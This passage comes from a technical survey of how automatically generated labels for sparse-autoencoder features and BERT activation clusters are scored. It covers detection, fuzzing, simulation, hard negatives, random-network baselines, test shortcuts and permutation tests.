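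| Automatic score | Uses a label | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|
| Example embedding | No | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | Yes | 0.77 |
| Intruder task done by a language model | No | 0.75 |
| Detection | Yes | 0.48 |

Example embedding uses a small model to turn passages into vectors and checks whether active passages lie closer to other active passages than to inactive ones. Its correlation with the human scores was only 0.42 until Paulo and Belrose trained the small model further for this purpose.

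Detection accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the human scores ($0.48^2 \approx 0.23$). This may be partly because fuzzing and the human task both mark tokens in the passages and detection doesn't. A detection score can also be low because the label is poor, even if the feature is easy to recognise. The human score doesn't involve a label, so we can't use it to tell which explanation is right. Detection was the most stable score overall in van der Ben and colleagues' experiments, so a score can be stable without correlating closely with human judgement.

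These correlations probably understate the real agreement, because the human scores were based on only 10 to 20 questions per feature and so were noisier than the automatic scores, which used 100. But the human scores came from two interpretability researchers, and more typical readers might find fewer patterns.

### Agreement among models instead of people

Paulo and Belrose also compared the intruder scores of several language models on 56 of the features. The scores of the four strongest models correlated with one another at 0.80 to 0.90, and with the human scores at 0.76 to 0.84. The human scores were mostly higher than the models', which suggests that the models weren't relying on patterns too obscure for people to see. A strong model therefore seems a reasonable substitute for human judges when estimating how many of an SAE's features people could make sense of.

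It is much less clear that agreement among several models shows a particular label is correct. If three labellers each get 20% of their labels wrong independently, all three will be wrong on only 0.8% of clusters. But if they share a flaw, such as overlooking spelling, they could all be wrong on the same 20%, and their agreement would look just as convincing.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a system that combines agreement among models with review by experts. They applied it to 16,384 SAE features from the language model Gemma 2 9B. Each feature had labels from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and each label had a fuzzing, a detection and an embedding score. To measure agreement, the system splits the labels into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. Each labeller's phrases have a total weight of 1. With three labellers, the consensus score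 works out as

$$S=\frac{1}{3}\sum_k\frac{m_k-1}{2}\,W_k$$

where $m_k$ is the number of labellers with a phrase in group $k$, and $W_k$ is the total weight of the phrases in that group. If all three write the same single phrase, $S$ is 1. If two agree and the third writes something else, $S$ is one third.

Kim and colleagues caution that shared biases can produce consensus, so they added the three scores. But the scores aren't fully independent of the labels, because Llama wrote one of the three labels and also did the scoring. The researchers acknowledge that Llama may favour its own labels, but expect classification tasks to reduce the problem.

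Three interpretability experts then used the system to sort the features into five categories. They inspected some features by hand, and a classifier trained on their decisions sorted the rest. The last column shows the lowest and highest totals among the three experts.

| Category | Meaning | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept without a clear boundary | 18–57 |
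| Well-explained | The labels capture what the active passages share | 7,319–8,403 |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a shared surface pattern, such as a word ending | 70–1,187 |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, field or tone | 243–731 |
| Noisy activation | The active passages have no coherent pattern | 7,123–7,613 |

Only a comparison of two features can reveal incoherent splitting. For example, one feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Both labels were accurate, so checking either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

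Noisy activation was by far the most common fault in all three experts' results. Kim and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the SAE and that better labelling prompts wouldn't fix them. But the totals are largely extrapolated, because each expert gave a final category to only 85 to 106 features by hand.

To test the categories, Kim and colleagues made a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had categorised by hand. One of the researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted these independently, and the researcher then chose the final answers after consulting the model's reasons. The experts' own decisions had F1 scores between 0.60 and 0.65, averaged over the five categories, while the classifier's scores were between 0.23 and 0.29. The classifier may do better on the full set of features, because the system was designed to pick difficult cases for the experts.

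A fully automatic version, which replaced the experts with fixed thresholds, scored 0.36. It recognised only 10% of the noisy features and classified 58% of them as well-explained. In the experts' sessions, the experts and the classifier together recognised between 67% and 87%. This is good evidence that labels can get good automatic scores even when the features have no coherent pattern. However, Kim and colleagues note that the reference set reflects one researcher's interpretation of the categories and isn't independent ground truth.

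The models' consensus can also influence the people checking it. One expert read the grouped phrases before looking at the passages. For one feature the main phrase was "missing", so the expert searched for that idea, found few matches and marked the labels as needing revision. The expert then looked more closely, found paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted the labels. The same expert reversed two other verdicts in this way. Kim and colleagues saw no such effect in the other two experts, who formed their own view first, and they recommend that order. Three reversals by one person are weak evidence, but the advice takes little effort to follow.

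Kim and colleagues also suggest sending only uncertain or borderline features to additional experts. This saves time, but a mistake that all the models share may not look uncertain, so it might never reach a person. One of the experts proposed also showing people a random sample of the features the system had sorted with confidence. The same could work for labels on which all the models agree. If people checked 100 of these labels at random and found no mistakes, the error rate among all such labels would probably be below 3%, counting only mistakes that people can recognise from the examples.

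## Testing a label on examples the labeller did not see

People can check only a few hundred labels, so researchers often check the rest with a scorer, a language model that uses only the label to predict which new examples belong to the cluster. If the label describes the cluster well, most of the predictions should be right.

### Splitting the examples

For a cluster, the test takes four steps:

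1. Run the clustering on all the activations, then divide each cluster's members at random into two parts.
2. Show the labeller one part, with some non-members if the prompt uses them, and have it write the label.
3. Mix the members in the other part with non-members that the labeller hasn't seen. Give the scorer this mixture and the label, and nothing else.
4. Compare the scorer's answers with the actual clusters.

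Because the split comes after the clustering, the test doesn't need a rule for assigning new words to clusters, so such a rule can't cause a low score. But a cluster often contains the same word several times. If "wins" appears in both parts, the test partly repeats what the labeller saw, so it is safer to keep all occurrences of a word in the same part.

The test also needs enough examples. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, the scorer judged each SAE feature's label on only five texts that activated the feature and five that didn't. The researchers trusted a label if its F1 score was above 0.9. With so few texts, a label passes only if the scorer accepts all five activating texts and at most one of the others. A label that fits every activating text, but also a fifth of all texts that don't activate the feature, would pass about 74% of the time.

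The labels that passed with one mistake include "Natural Phenomena and Processes" and "Human Behavior and Decision-Making". Ten texts are too few to tell whether the mistake was due to chance or these labels are too broad. The framework the researchers adapted contrasts active texts with silent ones, but they gave the labeller only the ten strongest active texts, so it saw no silent texts that could have shown a label was too broad.

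### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

Three scoring methods are common for neurons and SAE features. They differ in what the scorer has to predict.

| Method | What the scorer gets | What it returns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The label and a passage | A predicted activation for every token | Correlation of predicted and true activations |
| Detection | The label and whole passages | Yes or no for each passage | Balanced accuracy |
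| Fuzzing | The label and passages with some tokens marked | Yes or no: do all the marked tokens fit? | Balanced accuracy |

Simulation comes from OpenAI's study of GPT-2 neurons. If $a_i$ is the true activation at token $i$ and $s_i$ is the scorer's prediction, the score is

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are the averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the true values, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

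For detection and fuzzing, let TP and FN be the numbers of active examples that the scorer accepts and rejects, and TN and FP the numbers of inactive examples that it rejects and accepts. Then

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac12\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Paulo and colleagues show the scorer five passages at a time and ask for a list of ones and zeros. One sample label in their prompts is about positions in American football, especially the tight end. In the fuzzing version, a passage about offensive line coaches has the words "about" and "men" marked. It gets a zero because those words don't name a position, even though the passage is about football.

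The same label can score very differently under different methods. One SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B had a label about verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing, where the scorer saw the verb marked, but 0.43 on detection, where it saw the whole passage with nothing marked. Nearly any passage contains such a verb, so the label did little to help the scorer tell which passages activated the feature. Another label, about web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. For fuzzing, the scorer only had to tell marked web addresses from other marked text. For simulation, it had to work out which part of the address activated the feature.

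Across 800 labels, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 labels matched particular passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Paulo and Belrose later compared the methods with human scores and also found that fuzzing agreed more closely than detection.

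With Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer and 100 passages per feature, Paulo and colleagues estimate that scoring labels for 100,000 features would cost $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation. Even detection costs roughly thirty times as much as writing the labels.

Cluster membership is yes or no, so there is no strength for simulation to predict. If the scorer also answers yes or no, the correlation reduces to

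$$\phi=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

which is another way of summarising the right and wrong answers. Detection works without changes if each activation stands for a whole sentence, as in Venhoff and colleagues' study of reasoning steps. It works badly for clusters of words, because a sentence with one member of the verb cluster also contains many words from other clusters. Fuzzing adapts more easily. The researcher marks one word in each sentence, a member in half of them and a non-member in the rest, and asks whether the label fits the marked word.

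### What the scores look like

For an SAE with 131,000 features in Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that labels had median scores of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.63 on detection. Labels for neurons had much lower medians, about 0.6, even when the researchers counted a neuron as active only if it was among the 32 strongest on a token.

These scores depend on the scorer as well as the label. When the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did the scoring, the median detection score fell from 0.74 to 0.70. It fell by the same amount when Llama 8B wrote the labels and a larger model scored them. Someone who sees only a low score can't tell whether the label was poor or the scorer misapplied a good one.

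Human-written labels for 100 features scored 0.75 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, about the same as labels from the best language models, and scored highest on simulation. So human labels do not always score as low as they did in Parkhamchuk and Payne's study.

### Hard negatives

The choice of non-members can determine the result. For example, a scorer might test two labels on BERT's cluster of third-person present-tense verbs, such as "wins" and "says". The numbers in the table are invented.

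| Label | Members accepted | Random non-members accepted | Other verb forms accepted | Balanced accuracy, random | Balanced accuracy, other verb forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Actions in the news" | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| "Third-person singular present verbs" | 48 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The vague label scores 0.90 against random non-members, which are mostly nouns, names and numbers that hardly anyone would call actions. The other verb forms, such as "won" and "winning", are hard negatives. They fit the vague label about as well as the members do, so its score against them falls almost to chance. With 50 examples of each kind, the margin of error on a score of 0.90 is about 0.06, so the test with random non-members doesn't clearly show which label is better.

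Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own scores. Most SAE features are active in less than 0.1% of the text, so random passages rarely contain the relevant word. A test with such passages can't show whether a feature responds to a word in general or only in certain contexts. They suggest using passages that activate features with similar decoder directions, and cite earlier work in which many labels failed to distinguish between such features.

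The sibling cluster or the cluster with the nearest mean is an obvious source of hard negatives. A researcher should choose these negatives before seeing the label, so as to test rival labels on the same examples. Adding some words that fit the label but lie outside the cluster also helps, because a broad label may fit words that the siblings don't contain.

A low score against a sibling can be due to the clustering rather than the label. The clustering may have cut a continuous group of activations in two, and no short phrase could then separate the halves. Scoring the sibling's label on the same words would help to test for this. If neither label can separate the two clusters but a single label fits both together, the division is doubtful.

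### Why a good score can go with mostly wrong answers

Balanced accuracy gives members and non-members equal weight, but in the corpus non-members vastly outnumber members. This matters to anyone who wants to use a label to find a cluster's members. Let $\pi$ be the share of all words that belong to the cluster. Sensitivity is the share of members that the label accepts, and specificity is the share of non-members that it rejects. The share of accepted words that really belong, the precision, is

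$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\cdot\pi}{\text{sensitivity}\cdot\pi+(1-\text{specificity})(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose there are 600 clusters of equal size, and a label has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Its balanced accuracy is 0.925. Since $\pi$ is 1/600, its precision is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.05\times 599}\approx 0.03$$

In one of the layers Mousi and colleagues studied, with 250,000 activations, this label would match about 375 members of the cluster and nearly 12,500 words from other clusters.

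For half of the accepted words to be members, the label could accept no more than about 0.15% of non-members. Testing 50 non-members is not enough to establish a rate that low. Even if the scorer wrongly accepted none of 2,000 random non-members, the researcher could only conclude that the rate was probably below 0.15%.

The F1 score depends on the same proportions. For this label, it is 0.92 on a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, and 0.06 on the whole layer. An F1 score means little unless the researcher also gives the share of members in the test.

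### Scores that miss a label that is too broad

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 scoring measures for this kind of weakness. Their introductory example is an invented neuron that activates on pictures of pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The labels "pet" and "animal" both get perfect recall because they fit every picture that activates the neuron. Precision is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet" because the neuron activates on every picture they fit, so neither measure on its own can pick out "pet" as the right label.

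Two tests check whether a measure of label quality detects bad labels. The missing labels test takes the correct label's list of matching examples and randomly deletes half of them, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds random non-matching examples until the list is twice as long, which imitates a label that is too broad. A good measure should give the altered list a lower score, and it passes if the score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units.

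The table applies these changes to a perfect label for one of 600 equal clusters. Intersection over union is the number of accepted members divided by the number of words that are members, accepted, or both.

| Measure | Perfect label | Half the matches missing | Twice as many matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9992 |
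| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Intersection over union | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Half of the words that the broad label accepts are wrong, yet its balanced accuracy falls by less than 0.001. Balanced accuracy measures wrongly accepted words as a share of all non-members, and here that share is only 0.17%.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran their tests on simulated units and on real ones from image and language models. Five measures passed: F1, intersection over union, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds. For real units, balanced accuracy detected the extra matches in only 54% of cases. The failures came mostly from units that are rarely active. In the simulations, every measure except recall detected the extra matches when a unit was active on more than 10% of inputs. Results were similar when they used real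 broader categories instead of random additions.

The way researchers choose examples can also make a measure fail when it would otherwise pass. Correlation detected the extra matches in 99.9% of cases on the full data, but in only 60% when half of the examples came from the strongest activations and half were random. Simulation scoring usually uses this mixture. Asking people whether a label fits the strongest examples is weaker still, because it measures only recall.

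F1 has a similar problem on a small balanced test. With 50 random non-members, the test has only about an 8% chance of including any of the broad label's extra matches, so F1 would usually stay at 1. F1 passes because Oikarinen and colleagues calculated it at the units' natural frequencies. Researchers who can't score enough examples to do that can use hard negatives, which are words a broad label is likely to accept wrongly.

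These tests set a minimum standard, but failing one doesn't make a measure useless. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested each measure on neurons whose correct labels they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer, to see whether it ranked correct labels above wrong ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect. F1 (0.81) and balanced accuracy (0.80) did about equally well on this easier task, while recall reached only 0.67.

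### Telling a bad label from a bad feature

A low score may mean that the label is wrong, or that the feature responds to such a mixture of texts that no short label could be right. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, try to tell these cases apart by giving each label several scores:

- **Clarity:** A language model writes texts that fit the label. Clarity is high if these texts activate the feature more strongly than random texts do.
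- **Responsiveness:** A language model reads real texts and rates how clearly each one expresses the label, from 0 to 2. Responsiveness is high if texts rated 2 activate the feature more strongly than texts rated 0.
- **Purity:** This uses the same ratings but asks whether the strongest activations come only from texts that fit the label.

A fourth score, faithfulness, involves changing the feature's activation (see the section on testing whether the network uses what the label names).

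Clarity and responsiveness have the same formula. If $q$ is the share of pairs in which the fitting text activates the feature more strongly than the other text, the score is $|2q-1|$, which is 0 at chance and 1 when the two groups separate perfectly. Purity is the average precision,

$$AP=\sum_j (r_j-r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

where $p_j$ and $r_j$ are the precision and recall when only activations above the $j$-th threshold count.

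One SAE feature responded to the idiom "under one's belt", but its label was "belt". Its responsiveness and purity were high and its clarity was low, which suggests that the feature is sound but the label is imprecise. The real texts in the sample probably contained few other uses of the word, while a language model asked to write about belts may well write about leather ones, and those texts then act as hard negatives. Another feature responded to "each" but also to many unrelated words, and had low clarity and purity. A third had a label that captured its main meaning, but its low purity showed that it had other meanings too.

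Low purity can mean that the feature is a jumble, or that it has two describable meanings and the label names only one. Puri and colleagues accept a feature with unrelated meanings if its label covers all of them, so the only way to tell may be to write a longer label and test again.

Their results also show that choosing labels by a single score is risky. They took labels for neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that another group had written and scored by simulation, and compared the top 10% by that score with the rest of the sample. The top labels were only slightly better on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Simulation had tended to give high scores to labels for neurons that also respond strongly to inputs the label doesn't describe.

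Puri and colleagues leave out texts with the middle rating, "partially expressed", when they calculate responsiveness and purity. In one set of ratings, GPT-4o gave 24,766 texts this middle rating and 19,716 the top one. Leaving out so many doubtful cases probably makes labels look more precise than they are. Clarity relies on texts written from the label, so it favours labels that are too narrow, as does the generative accuracy in SAGE's evaluation.

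### When a unit misses texts that fit

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test SAE features without using labels. They give GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activate a feature and ask for ten new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it. In early trials, when they added an automatically generated label to the prompt, the new texts activated the feature less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

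They applied the method to an SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) responded to no more than half of the new texts, and 23 responded to no more than a fifth. A label for such a feature can describe all the known examples correctly and still mislead, because the feature does not respond to many other texts that fit the label equally well.

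The new texts might have failed to activate a feature because they were bad imitations of its known examples. To check this, annotators, who included at least one of the researchers, compared texts with the known examples without knowing where each text came from. They called 79% of the new texts that had failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, against 83% of texts that did activate it. These figures are rough because the check included only 62 failed texts, but the annotators rated only one text unrelated.

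SAEs with more features were less sensitive on average. Sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. The comparison isn't quite even, because Tian and colleagues excluded 51% of features from the smaller SAEs and 79% from the largest. The excluded features were rare or often stopped activating when the passages were shortened.

Puri and colleagues found that labels from a wider SAE scored lower, with clarity falling from 0.57 to 0.46 between 16,000 and 65,000 features. Paulo and colleagues found the opposite on detection and fuzzing, where labels from an SAE with 131,000 features scored slightly higher than labels from one with 16,000. The results may differ because the tests do. Passages that activate a narrow feature are easy to tell from random ones, but it is harder to write a label precise enough that new text based on it activates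 the feature. Increasing the number of clusters could similarly raise scores when labels are tested against random words and lower them when the comparison words come from sibling clusters.

Feature absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. A feature for mathematics may not activate on algebra because a more specific algebra feature activates instead. Clusters have a similar problem, because each word can belong to only one. If "wins" and "beats" go to a cluster of sports verbs, a cluster of other third-person verbs will lack them, although its label fits them. The scorer will then accept words that are in other clusters, and the researcher can correct this only by adding an exception to the label.

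Measuring sensitivity for clusters would again require an assignment rule, since a newly written sentence was not part of the original clustering. A researcher would first have to check how often the rule puts known members into the right cluster.

### Rebuilding the activation from its description

Researchers can also judge a description by how much of the original activation can be recovered from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic use this measure to train a system in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The system describes single activations instead of neurons, SAE features or clusters. One language model reads an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from this text alone. The researchers train both models together to make the rebuilt activation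 as close as possible to the original.

They score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\hat h$ is the rebuilt version and $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect copy scores 1. The models were first trained on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and this training gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

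In principle, the descriptions could pass information between the two models in a private code, without being true in ordinary English. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the plain meaning of the text.

The descriptions contain many false statements about the text the network was reading. For example, a description of a passage about a historical dynasty might include a king the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a substantial rate of such errors, which stayed roughly flat during training although the reconstruction scores kept improving. Statements about the general theme were right more often than statements about names or quotations.

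The researchers also deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims worsened it more on average than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence that any one sentence is true. The researchers could also only count errors about the input text. Claims about what the network was planning or suspecting are harder to check, and the describing model might infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

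A researcher could adapt the method to cluster labels by rebuilding an activation from each label and checking whether it lies closest to the mean of the right cluster. A label such as "decimal numbers" would probably not reliably identify either BERT's cluster of percentages or its cluster of sums of money. But short labels differ greatly from the long descriptions that the rebuilding model learned from, so that model would need new training, which takes a lot of computing power. For the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3, the main training stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

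## Comparing labels with null baselines

The median label in Paulo and colleagues' largest test scored about 0.75 on detection and fuzzing, where guessing would score 0.5. Guessing is a weak baseline. A label can beat it because the test examples are easy to tell apart, or because almost any group of activations has a pattern that someone can describe.

A null baseline is the score an evaluation produces when the claimed property is absent. For the claim that a network learned a concept, a suitable baseline is the score from an untrained network. For the claim that a label's wording captures the cluster, the baseline is the score obtained when the scorer ignores the label or is given the wrong one. A score supports the claim only to the extent that it exceeds the baseline.

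### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on activations from the Pythia family of language models, with sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model.

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
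| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Random |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random | Random |
| Step 0 | Values before training | Values before training |
| Control | New noise at every occurrence of a token | Trained |

The researchers made the re-randomised versions by drawing noise with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix, which kept the weights at a realistic scale. In the control, a word has a different vector each time it occurs, so the activations carry no consistent information about the text. Labels for the control's features should therefore score no better than guessing.

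The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and scored them by fuzzing, in which it judged whether marked tokens fitted the label. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Results were similar with detection scoring, and with SAEs trained on ten times as much text, which the researchers tried for a few model sizes.

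Some of the labels for random networks are accurate. One feature of the step-0 version was active on the word "papers", and its label describes that word in contexts such as academic papers and court documents. The network was untrained, but it gave the token the same starting vector each time, and its random layers preserved enough of that vector for an SAE to find.

Heap and colleagues show with a simple model why random weights can preserve such structure. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

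$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of $z$ are still active. Real layers also contain non-linear steps. In the researchers' small experiments, these steps preserved or even strengthened the sparse structure. The researchers do not determine which effect explains the Pythia results.

Other labels for random networks are misleading. A feature in a fully re-randomised network was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama described the feature as responding to nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. Someone browsing a list of such labels could conclude that the network represents authority, when the feature only responds to one token.

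### Single tokens and abstract features

To look for a difference that the label scores missed, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. Let $p_t$ be the share of the feature's total activation, over its strongest examples, that falls on token $t$. The entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t$$

It is 0 if the feature is active on a single token and rises as the activation spreads over more of them.

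Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks. In the randomised networks it was generally lower and did not rise this way, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. The control's features had high entropy but low label scores, because they were active on many tokens with no common pattern. Only the trained networks had features with high entropy and high label scores. These features were active on many different tokens that still fitted one description.

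The labels from random networks can therefore accurately describe simple token patterns without showing that the network learned anything. Heap and colleagues found that an average label score can't show whether SAEs find anything more in trained networks, but they don't claim that SAEs find nothing more. Entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction, since a feature active on unrelated tokens also has high entropy, but entropy and the label score together separated trained from random networks better than the label score alone.

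Random networks don't always score so well. Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that label scores clearly distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues consider this consistent with their own results, because their randomised versions of small models such as Pythia-70M scored relatively low, while those of larger models scored closer to the trained originals. They also cite work on chess-playing networks, where SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They suggest that language differs because a single word often already stands for a rare concept, whereas a useful chess concept need not be rare.

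The experiment covered SAE features, but clusters probably have the same problem. In a BERT with random weights, occurrences of the same word would still start from the same vector, and words that share a piece would start from partly similar vectors. Ward's method could group these occurrences, and a labeller could correctly name the spelling they share. A cluster of different animals would be much harder to explain by similar starting vectors if the embeddings were random too, because the vectors for "cat" and "horse" would be unrelated. If only the later layers were random, the trained embeddings might already place those words close together.

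### Autoencoders with frozen random parts

Randomising the network tests whether a label reflects something the network learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and instead fixed parts of the SAE at random values. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** Each feature keeps a random direction, but training can still change which texts activate it.
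- **Soft-frozen decoder:** Each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.
- **Frozen encoder:** A random direction determines how strongly each text registers on a feature. Training can change only the threshold for activation and the decoder.

The researchers took 200 features from each SAE trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each feature from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly. A second copy of the model then used the label to classify 50 passages that activated the feature and 50 random ones that didn't. It classified an average of 90% of passages correctly with labels for one type of fully trained SAE, and 88% with labels for the soft-frozen version. The restricted SAEs also scored close to the trained ones in a test of how well single features identify known concepts (0.69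 against 0.72).

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on current tests don't show that an SAE has found meaningful features. The soft-frozen result is weaker support for this than it first appears, because the constraint leaves training a lot of freedom. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two random directions in this network's 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. So each feature can move a long way towards something useful. Its encoder, which determines which passages the labeller sees, is also free to learn.

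The frozen encoder is the stricter baseline for a label because it makes the pattern of activation largely random. Only about 30% of its features had labels that scored above 0.7, so removing most of what training contributes to that pattern did lower label scores. It is still striking that so many of these features had fairly successful labels, and this agrees with Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding that random directions in BERT often have top sentences with a clear pattern.

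The researchers also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions to check whether SAEs recovered them. In the simplest version, one popular type of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found only 3 of the directions, while another type found 99.9% of them. This test involved no labels, but it shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features.

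A similar baseline for k-means would be to pick K activations at random as centres and assign every other activation to the nearest centre, without updating the centres afterwards. If labels for these groups scored as well as labels for the finished clusters, the scores would not be evidence that the algorithm had found natural groups.

### Scoring without reading the label

A high score can also come from how researchers build the test. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, the public catalogue of features, for 500 random SAE features of GPT-2 Small. Each test had 20 passages that activated the feature and five that didn't. Neuronpedia had cut each activating passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so that activation usually fell on the ninth token. The software marked the active tokens in these passages and tokens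 at random positions in the others.

Chen wrote a rule that outputs yes whenever the ninth token is marked. It uses neither the label nor the text, yet its balanced accuracy was 0.979, compared with an average of 0.838 for the language models that had scored the labels for Neuronpedia. Chen found similar shortcuts in other test data. The figures in the table are balanced accuracies for fuzzing and correlations for simulation.

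| Test data | Rule | Rule's score | Language model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small features, fuzzing | Yes if the centre token is marked | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2 Small features, fuzzing | Yes if the number of marks differs from the number in non-activating passages | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 2 2B features, fuzzing | The same rule about the number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| GPT-2 XL neurons, simulation | Predict activity throughout the first five passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |

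The simulation rule works because OpenAI's files list each neuron's five strongest passages first. GPT-4 never saw that order, so it can't have used it to make its predictions. The Gemma result comes from only 12 features.

The headline figure of 0.979 depends on reconstructed marks. Neuronpedia stored the scorers' answers but not which tokens the software had marked, so Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in the non-activating passages instead fell at uniformly random positions, the centre rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models in 523 of 1,001 runs, which is compatible with chance. The rule about the number of marks doesn't depend on their positions, so this uncertainty affects its score much less.

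The language models also show little sign of having used the centre mark. Chen looked at passages where the mark pointed to the wrong answer, in a separate set made up of the first 50 features of the same SAE. Each of three scorers accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 activating passages without a centre mark and rejected all five non-activating passages that had one, but 16 passages per scorer are too few to settle the matter. The scorers tended to do better on features where the rule based on the number of marks did well, which could mean that they used that cue or that some features are easier.

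So the stored scores may still reflect the labels, but their level can't show that they do. Chen gives a limit on how well any rule can do from the marks alone. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the distributions of marks in activating and non-activating passages, and let $\text{TV}$ be the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of mark patterns. Then

$$\text{balanced accuracy}\le\tfrac12\bigl(1+\text{TV}(P_+,P_-)\bigr)$$

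If the two distributions are the same, TV is 0 and no such rule can beat 0.5. A researcher who adapts fuzzing to clusters should therefore mark one word in every sentence, with members and non-members appearing equally often at each position. Chen proposes this matching but does not build such a test.

For simulation, Chen built passages without the position cue by cutting web text at random points. Over 49 features, a commercial model called Jev reached a correlation of 0.331 when given the real labels and 0.013 when the labels were shuffled between features. The best rule that always predicted activity at one fixed position scored 0.015. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. These labels clearly carried information about the features, and the comparison with shuffled labels is much better evidence of that than the higher scores on Neuronpedia's passages.

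Another fault was in Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software. The version that Chen examined drew the labelling examples and the test examples with the same random seed, so the labeller had already seen 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature. Researchers who rely on such software may wrongly believe that all their test examples are held out.

### The permutation test

To test the label of one cluster against shuffled labels, a researcher keeps the scorer and the test examples the same and replaces the label with labels written for other clusters. Let $T$ be the score of the real label and $T_1,\dots,T_B$ the scores of $B$ replacements. The p-value is

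$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T\}}{1+B}$$

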